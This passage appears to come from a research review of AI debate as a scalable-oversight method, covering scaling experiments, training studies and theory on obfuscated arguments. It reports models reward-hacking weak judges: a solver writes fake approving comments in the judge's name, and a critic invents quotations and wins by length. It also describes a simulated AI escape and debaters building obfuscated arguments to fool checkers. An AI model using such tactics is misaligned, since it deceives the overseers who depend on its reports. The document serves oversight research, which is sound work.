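Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseer has a rating of G at some task and the system it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

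p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. The researchers measured general ability roughly, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then asked how much general ability helps on each side of an oversight task. They expected three stages: too little ability to play at all, then steady improvement, then a ceiling.

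In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. This held for three of four sets of questions, including one with questions that invite common misconceptions. In those sets, the debaters' skill largely cancelled out because a stronger liar faced a stronger opponent, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. But when the task was to find a hidden flaw in a program, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

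The overall figures are less comforting. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases for debate, 13.5% for the social deception game Mafia, 10.0% for the flawed programs and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate had by far the highest rate, but the games aren't equally hard to win by luck. A judge who chooses at random between two debaters is right half the time, which is better odds than a player has when guessing one culprit in a group.

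This complicates the prematurity view, which holds that debate should become valuable when judges fall far behind. That seems to be when its verdicts become least reliable. Both can be true, because debate's value to a lab depends on how much it improves the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge is right about today's tasks 90% of the time alone and 92% after a debate. On harder tasks the figures might be 65% and 80%, and on even harder ones 50% and 55%. The benefit grows and then shrinks, so there would be a middle range in which debate is worth using, and a lab could start too late as well as too soon.

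Some experimental results suggest such a range. Carro and colleagues note that in the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, when debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate could make judges less accurate both when they were the same model as the debaters and when they were much weaker. But nobody has varied the gap step by step while comparing debate with a plain grader. Engels and colleagues varied the gap without testing a plain grader, and Elasky and colleagues tested one with only a few pairs of models.

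A lab might avoid very large gaps by moving in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which is roughly what happens if it uses each generation to judge the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented game, the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Overseeing a system 400 points ahead in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate to fool the judge.

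### From a better verdict to a better reward

For the three successful pairs in the May study, the judge approved a smaller share of wrong solutions with debate than with consultancy, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because rewarding a bad answer teaches the model to produce more like it, whereas failing to reward a good one only slows learning a little.

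But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how a model will behave after training on its verdicts. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the 20% is spread evenly over every kind of wrong answer, right answers always earn more reward, and training should push the model towards them. If instead the judge nearly always approves wrong answers written in one style and nearly always rejects the rest, wrong answers in that style may earn more reward than right ones. Both judges would have the same accuracy in an experiment with finished models, but training with the second would reward a model for finding that style and using it all the time.

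Experiments on finished models can't settle whether debate would outperform a plain grader in training, because the models' answers and criticisms don't change in response to what the judge rewards.

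## What happens when models are trained on debate verdicts?

When Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, the judge didn't clearly become more accurate as the debaters improved. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that the judge became slightly more accurate. Both studies used questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. In the 2024 study, the debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable model that the researchers had trained further on earlier verdicts, and its only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the story.

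Whenever a debater had to speak during training, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side and let the debate continue from each. They then made the model more likely to give the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% afterwards. The judge was four percentage points more accurate on debates between two copies of the trained model. A consultant trained in the same way became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

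Having an opponent seems to have discouraged tricks. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted fewer and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, so the consultants had probably learned what worked on one particular judge.

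The opponent's replies, however, mattered little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so most of debate's nine-point lead came from hearing both sides. Verdicts were also just as accurate in debates where each side gave a single speech and could not reply.

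Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters' sides and measured the judge's accuracy. A lab would want to know whether the model's own answers improve, which can only be tested if the model chooses what to defend. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model to give better answers both alone and in discussion with other models, but its reward comes from checking the answers rather than from a judge's verdict.

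### Google DeepMind's maths experiment

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is the most direct test so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of a set of competition maths problems and kept the other half for testing. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

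The researchers compared four ways of rewarding the model:

- In the baseline, which is ordinary RLAIF, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes on whether its final answer is correct.
- In the two-turn debate, Bob criticises the solution before the judge votes.
- In the three-turn debate, Alice also replies to Bob.
- In RLVR, the reward comes from the answer key. The researchers expected this to be roughly the best result possible.

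Alice's reward, r, is her share of the judge's votes, and Bob's is 1 − r. The researchers train every turn of the debate at once. For each problem, they pick a turn at random, keep the earlier turns fixed, sample several versions of the chosen turn, and continue the debate from each one to a verdict. Training then makes the versions with higher rewards more likely.

They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict matches the answer key and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then

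MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose a model writes 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. Then the model learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 67 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The judge now accepts 91% of the solutions, up from 69%, although the model is no better at maths, and the MCC has dropped to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

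In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy on the test problems peaked and then declined. In the two-turn debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

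Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The percentage sounds more impressive than the two points it represents, and it is less certain because the researchers trained with the answer key only once. If another such run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

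Debate's stability matters more than the two-point gap between the peaks. The researchers found each peak by using the answer key to pick the best moment in each run. A lab without a key can't do that, and with the baseline it would probably train well past the peak. With debate, stopping late does little harm. The gap in practice is therefore between debate's plateau and the baseline's score when the lab stops training, and it could be much more than two points.

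Slower learning may explain some of this stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the training of two players under control, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A model that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weak spots. It is harder to explain debate's higher peak this way.

### What the baseline model learned

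Alice's tricks in the baseline were crude. She wrote comments approving her own solution as if they came from the judge or from Bob, who took no part in the baseline. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. Alice answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes next. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which includes the words "Easy win" and describes an imagined outcome in which Bob fails to find a flaw and the judge is satisfied.

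In the debates, Alice still took shortcuts but didn't develop these habits. When she claimed that an expression reached its minimum at a certain value, Bob objected in fewer than 100 words that no permitted numbers could produce that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and ruled against her. This is roughly what the inventors of debate had hoped for, with a short objection directing a weaker judge to the step that needed checking.

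Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her answers later got worse even faster. Both results are evidence against the idea that any simple change to the grader would have done as well as debate. But the researchers didn't compare debate with an obvious alternative, retraining the judge as the model found weaknesses in it. They expect debate to cope better with more capable models because the critic improves along with the solver, though they haven't yet shown this.

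### Weaker judges and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to under fifty words, so it had little chance of solving a problem itself. The baseline model fooled this judge faster than it had fooled the normal one. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a reply from Alice slowed it further. With all three turns, Alice became nearly as accurate when trained with the weakened judge as she had with the normal judge and two turns. The normal judge gained nothing from the third turn, since its verdicts were already staying reliable.

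A reply was useful because Bob had learned to bluff. Before the weakened judge, he regularly made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, often in bold type or capitals. Alice had no chance to answer him in the two-turn debate, but she could when there was a third turn. She also resorted to capitals and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative evidence for longer debates, though they admit that the debaters did not behave as they had hoped.

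Replies had made almost no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, but nobody had trained those critics to win. If debate was just too early, extra turns should become more useful as the judge falls further behind, and here they did. But a judge without time to think may differ from one that could never follow the argument. Each added turn also reduces the share of training spent on Alice's solutions, so slower learning could again explain some of the stability.

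In another test, the researchers told Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and reach a wrong answer. At first she obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that she wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without it, both in debate and in the baseline. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than lying about it. This is encouraging, but a prompt is a weak way to make a model deceptive. Kenton and colleagues recognise that a model that had learned a hidden goal over months of training might be much harder to correct.

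### The critic learned to cheat too

In the first debates, Bob had no word limit. His critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favor longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. This worked, and Alice's results were similar at all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The 2018 proposal also had the debaters make short statements, but it let a debater develop a complicated objection over many turns. Bob has only one turn, and some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

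It may also be hard to choose the right limit without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues had one, so they could see that the normal judge's verdicts held up when Bob wrote 100 words. In debates about research plans, a lab couldn't easily tell whether a critic who wins most of the time is exploiting the judge or finding real flaws in bad plans. The lab could choose the limit using maths problems and then apply it to research plans, but a limit that works for algebra may be far too tight for an argument about evidence.

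Asking Bob to be honest did not help either. The usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned him nothing, and he behaved the same way whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against Alice. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept this. They think the method still works as intended if Bob lies, because users will only see the kind of answer that Alice gives in her first turn.

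That is a reasonable defence if the two roles stay separate. But Alice and Bob are the same model, and half of its training rewards it for making accusations it may know to be false. Alice's maths didn't suffer, but the study doesn't show whether the model also became more willing to bluff outside debates, which a lab would want to know before releasing such a model. Training two separate models would avoid much of the problem but would double the memory needed for the weights.

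Bob's difficulties came partly from the judge. In a side experiment, the researchers froze Alice and used the answer key to reward Bob for saying correctly whether her solution was right. He learned to do this reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely in response to his arguments, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from. A critic that can tell whether a solution is right can still have trouble convincing the judge, which limits how much debate can be improved by improving only the debaters.

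Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak performance and made the software more complicated, and its two roles may have interfered with each other's learning. The study covers only tasks with checkable answers, where a lab would get a better model by using the correct answers for training.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with work from about the same time by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a model on maths with a weaker judge. The solver's answers improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In the longer version of the game, the critic would agree with a solution and then condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

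The answers were able to improve while the verdicts got worse because the solver's training depends on right answers being rewarded more than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 75% of the time. A harsh critic then lowers acceptance to 40% for right solutions and 10% for wrong ones. Only 55% of verdicts are now correct, but a right answer is still 30 points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the incentive to answer correctly is as strong as before.

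A critic that makes the judge reject all answers equally therefore does little harm. A critic is more dangerous if its attacks work better on some right answers than on wrong ones, for instance because the right answer is unfamiliar or takes longer to justify. The solver would then learn to avoid those right answers. Maths problems with one short answer leave little room for this, but research plans might leave a lot.

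Kenton and colleagues say that Wells and colleagues trained their model on easier problems, most of which it could already solve, and that the judge could already assess most solutions. They think Wells and colleagues therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, to leave room for improvement. In Google DeepMind's experiment, both the solver and the critic had something to learn from the start. This difference, together with the word limits, may explain why one team found that reward hacking got worse and the other found that debate reduced it. Carro and colleagues, who reviewed both studies, call debate promising for training but consider exploitation of the judge an unsolved problem.

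### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so the oversight team at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to compare debate designs. In 2026 it imitated training with best-of-N, which means sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Those roughly 52,500 texts cost about $500, even without any training. The test covered only 28 questions.

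The team could then simulate stronger or weaker optimisation from the same samples. If the judge ranks N solutions from worst (1) to best (N), the probability that best-of-n picks the solution with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% at random. To optimise the critic as well, the team first favoured the most damaging critiques of each solution, then the solutions that held up best against them.

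When the solver was optimised against the judge alone, it won more often on programming problems but was right less often. Adding a critic removed most of this effect on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. Optimising the critic made almost no further difference. A reply helped with programming and grid puzzles but made the Lean results worse. Giving the solver more room to think accounted for the gains on the Lean problems, but not for those on programming or grid puzzles.

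This is a problem for debate because if an ordinary critic that was never trained to win does as well as a trained one, a lab can add a critic to its grader and skip the self-play. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critiques added little except on programming problems with replies.

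One of the transcripts also shows a critic reaching the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a certain network. In the simplest case that reveals the error, three points in a row with the walker starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6 and wrongly concluded that the formula worked here, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique arrived at 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct average is 5, because the first step takes the walker to one end and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average.

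Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that Bob, the critic, has to train with Alice. In preliminary tests, they used finished models as critics that did not learn alongside her, and the results were no better than the baseline.

The different amounts of optimisation could explain this. Best-of-N works on each question separately, so a trick that fools the judge on one question can't spread to the next, but training lets it spread, apparently quite easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model's skill at convincing the judge still carried over to new problems better than its skill at maths did. They suggest that a judge makes much the same mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A fixed critic may be enough at first and then fail once the solver learns to get past it. Arcadia's team also thinks that harder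 questions or stronger optimisation might show a benefit from training the critic.

### When training barely changed the model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the clearest failure. They tried prover-estimator debate, a newer design meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates the probability that each is true. They trained small Llama models, starting with a one-billion-parameter model, on questions about long stories. A larger model, standing in for a reliable human, decided whether the final small claims were true.

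The training did very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its guesses in a sample debate were close to 50% at every step. The prover often broke a claim into pieces that had little to do with it. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 training rounds.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that are good in theory don't automatically give a model something it can learn in practice. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. By one measure, the prover hardly changed from its starting point, so the incentives had little effect on it, good or bad. Guan and Hou list the small models, short debates and noisy labels among the likely causes. The rewards also didn't come from a weak judge's verdicts. The experiment mainly shows that a model has to be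 able to break down an argument sensibly before anyone can train it to do so honestly, which fits the view that earlier attempts at debate came too soon.

### Is the opponent only a brake?

A 2026 version of the original image game raises a subtler doubt about the successes. The judge sees four of an image's 36 squares and has to say what the image shows. A computer searches for the best possible moves, so the results don't depend on how well the players have learned the game. With a frozen judge, a consultant playing alone became less accurate the harder it optimised, by 3 to 23 percentage points depending on the images. Adding an opponent prevented most of this decline.

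However, debate was hardly better than averaging the judge's guesses over random sets of squares. Once the judge had also trained on the game, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. The opponent had apparently stopped the first player from using the few sets of squares that fool an untrained judge. It had not helped the judge solve problems the judge couldn't solve alone, which debate should do if the analogy with complexity theory holds.

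The same could be true of Google DeepMind's critic, since its judge was frozen too, and Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge's verdicts stable. The comparison with images is limited because Bob can point to a faulty step and explain why it is faulty, which squares can't do. Even a critic that only acts as a brake would be worth having if it let a lab train for longer without harm. But a lab might get the same benefit with fewer resources by retraining its judge.

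### What this means for the two views

In the largest training experiment so far, debate did better than a plain grader on the measure that matters, and the advantage emerged during training, as its inventors' argument would lead us to expect. Those who think debate failed can therefore no longer argue that it does no better than a plain grader.

The failure view still has substantial support. The gain in peak accuracy was small, the critic cheated until the researchers restricted it, and an untrained critic may provide much of the benefit. Given these results, a lab manager with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer to spend it on better graders.

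The history gives some support to the view that debate was tried too early. Anthropic's debaters in 2023 could not sustain an argument over several rounds, and the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained in 2024 gained almost nothing from replying to each other. By 2026, a trained critic could find a faulty step in a competition problem and explain it in a few sentences. Debate seems to require that skill, which earlier models largely lacked.

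But Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit on ordinary competition maths rather than superhuman tasks, with a judge only slightly weaker than the model it trained. So the weakness of the models may explain why labs left debate out in 2023, but it explains much less about 2025 and 2026. For those years, the more likely explanation is that hardly anyone had tested debate properly, with a capable model, a task the model hadn't already mastered and a critic that couldn't win just by writing more.

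## Do the theoretical objections show that debate cannot work?

Google DeepMind's critic could often refute a wrong solution in under 100 words because it could find a faulty step. But some false arguments have no fault that either debater can find. OpenAI encountered such arguments in 2019 and 2020, when it used human debaters because language models were too weak to debate.

### What went wrong when people debated

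If you pay a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and wrong answers. OpenAI wanted rules that would make a physicist honest in front of such a judge, and hoped the same rules would work on a model. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first half-year of experiments. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other used any available trick to defend a worse one.

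The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts (it stays the same). Judges had ten minutes, and the team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time. The first judges, hired online, rushed through the task. But smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer either. In later experiments the team accepted only judges who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were attentive but still needed help.

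The researchers closed loopholes in the rules one at a time. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points, so the researchers required each round to narrow the debate to one disputed claim.

The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which half of the argument was under attack. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer. Models are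 easy to copy, but human debaters had to use a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate, or go back and replay it.

Debaters could also gain by overstating their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. The team dealt with this by scoring stated probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

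### The flaw that remained

Barnes ran into the last problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

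In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often build obfuscated arguments on purpose. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that only a few steps are wrong, but neither can find those steps. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

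They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that Bob can't settle. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but Bob doesn't know which. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds, her argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false.

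Suppose each step is now small enough for the judge to check. If Bob has to guess which half contains the error in every round, he reaches the false step once in 1,024 debates. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of hitting the false one is 20/1,024, or about 2%. A judge who began with even odds that the argument was sound, and then found nothing wrong in 20 steps, should now put the probability at

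0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 50.5%

so the checking was almost worthless. To have an even chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 512 steps. With twenty rounds of splitting, the argument would have more than a million steps. In the prime-counting game, Bob never had this difficulty because he could count the primes himself and always knew which half was wrong.

The judge can't reject a long argument just because the opponent insists it contains a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments. Each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

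Barnes and Christiano didn't measure how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. So their work shows that people can build such arguments, but not how often a model would learn to. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained used cruder tricks, namely made-up quotations and sheer length.

The finding nevertheless lowered their hopes for debate. They had wanted it to verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose individual steps people could understand, however long the argument was. They now thought it could verify only arguments that were small compared with the computation used in training, or that would still hold despite a few errors. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can be rightly 90% sure of something after years of experience without being able to write out a proof for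 a layperson.

### Writing everything out

The original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could find any error, however well Alice had hidden it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2023. In their doubly-efficient debate, the debaters write out their full reasoning in steps that a person could check. The opponent picks out a wrong step, and the judge rules on that step alone. In the simplest version, if the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

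In the example with 1,024 steps, Bob would check every step and find the false one, provided he could predict what a person would say about each. A human rater would have to see only a few sentences of a long legal contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human judges whose answers vary randomly, and checked its main theorem in Lean.

Doubly-efficient debate still requires a model to write out the whole argument, which gives up the prime-counting game's shortcut of following a single path. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that people could judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Doubly-efficient debate therefore solves the problem only for arguments short enough to write out.

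### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back the single path but changed Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false step. He has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. Slightly simplified, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer fits his estimate.
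2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If his new probabilities imply a different figure for the larger claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains by having predicted the direction of the change, and loses if she predicted the opposite.
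5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with larger rewards.
6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The honest debater in OpenAI's experiments could say little more than this and often had no way to win. Under the new rules, Bob's answer is enough because Alice cannot expect to gain by betting against it. If she picks a part at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

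Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low without needing vastly more computation than she does. But in their bound, Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts Alice divides each claim into. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for the ten parts in the example, so the guarantee is useful only if q is very small.

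An honest Alice has a harder time winning than before, because Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of a true argument, and the rules can't distinguish a true argument that depends on every step from an obfuscated one. She is sure of winning only if she can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable. Suppose the answers to the smaller questions change at random, each with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, so a small ρ means that a few errors don't matter much. When Alice has only unstable arguments, she tends to lose even if she is right. A lab would therefore lose some correct answers, but it wouldn't be rewarding false ones.

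The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and a revision with their names on it appeared in July 2026. Two weaknesses remained. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with lying about particular ones. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so he may need a new one whenever she changes hers, which happens constantly in training. Guan and Hou's attempt to train this kind of debate provides little evidence about either weakness, since their small models learned almost nothing.

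### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both weaknesses with a simpler game. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

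Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice reports that 66 of 99 papers do. If most papers in fact don't support the claim, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. Bob has a better than one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and ten independent tries would catch her at least 94% of the time. If Alice had reported 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can instead reject that argument as too fragile without reading any of the papers.

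Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to the stability measure ρ. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority and n for a conclusion that requires all n claims to be true. If an argument has d levels, each with a fragility of at most ρ, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones at each of five levels, the full argument ends in about 9.5 billion claims. If ρ is 4, each debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. That is far less work than checking every claim. Debate saves no work on the earlier logical argument. Each of its ten splits requires both halves to be true, so ρ is 2, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the same as the number of steps in the argument.

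The new guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that if a method can learn about human judgements only by asking for them, it cannot do fundamentally better than about ρᵈ judgements. So a cleverer game alone would not fix obfuscation in arguments that depend on every step. Getting around the limit would require knowing something about how people judge, beyond their answers, or perhaps making better use of Bob's own ability to solve the problem.

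The game might also be hard to learn from. A lab that ran one debate per answer could reward a lie 1,023 times out of 1,024. Honesty would still bring slightly more reward, because an honest Alice with a robust argument never loses, but a model might need an enormous number of debates to learn this. Both sides also have to agree in advance on how the smaller claims determine the larger one. Counting papers, for example, is a poor rule if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

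If debate works only for robust arguments, a lab might not need the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They designed protocols in which a single untrusted model proves its work to a weak checker. Other theorists had proved that no such single-model method can cover every computation that relies on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi showed that such a method can work when the result would survive a small share of wrong human answers, because the checker can then test a few answers at random. This gives some theoretical support to the view that cheaper methods can replace debate. But their checker needs an exact description of the whole computation at the start, which few research plans have, whereas Alice can develop her argument during the debate.

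### Can training find the honest strategy?

These theorems show that a good strategy exists. A lab also needs its training to find one, and the OpenAI team saw early that it might not. They told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. A judge who follows that instruction may reward perfect honesty but not a small improvement by a debater who still lies a little, and training works by small improvements. The team also suspected that debates with cross-examination have no equilibrium, because each debater has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

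Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists have mostly studied how to check an answer and neglected how a model would learn to give the right one. The classical theory is about solving the hardest cases of hard computational problems, and they doubt that a very capable AI will be good at this. They think its advantage is more likely to come from having learned things about the world that people haven't, in which case the theory should start from learning.

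In their model, a Proposer answers a series of questions and a Responder disputes the answers. At first neither knows how the judge decides. They see the verdicts but never the true answers, and the same is true of an AI trained on debates about research plans.

One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. With one argument, the verdict is correct whatever the Responder says, while with the other, the verdict depends on the Responder's reply. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after losing. The Responder tries to minimize its worst-case losses, but in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does, so this goal gives it no reason to argue well. If its replies happen to help the Proposer, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, as it does a quarter of the time, never loses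 and so never changes them. If the Responder instead tries not to lose rounds it could have won, the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

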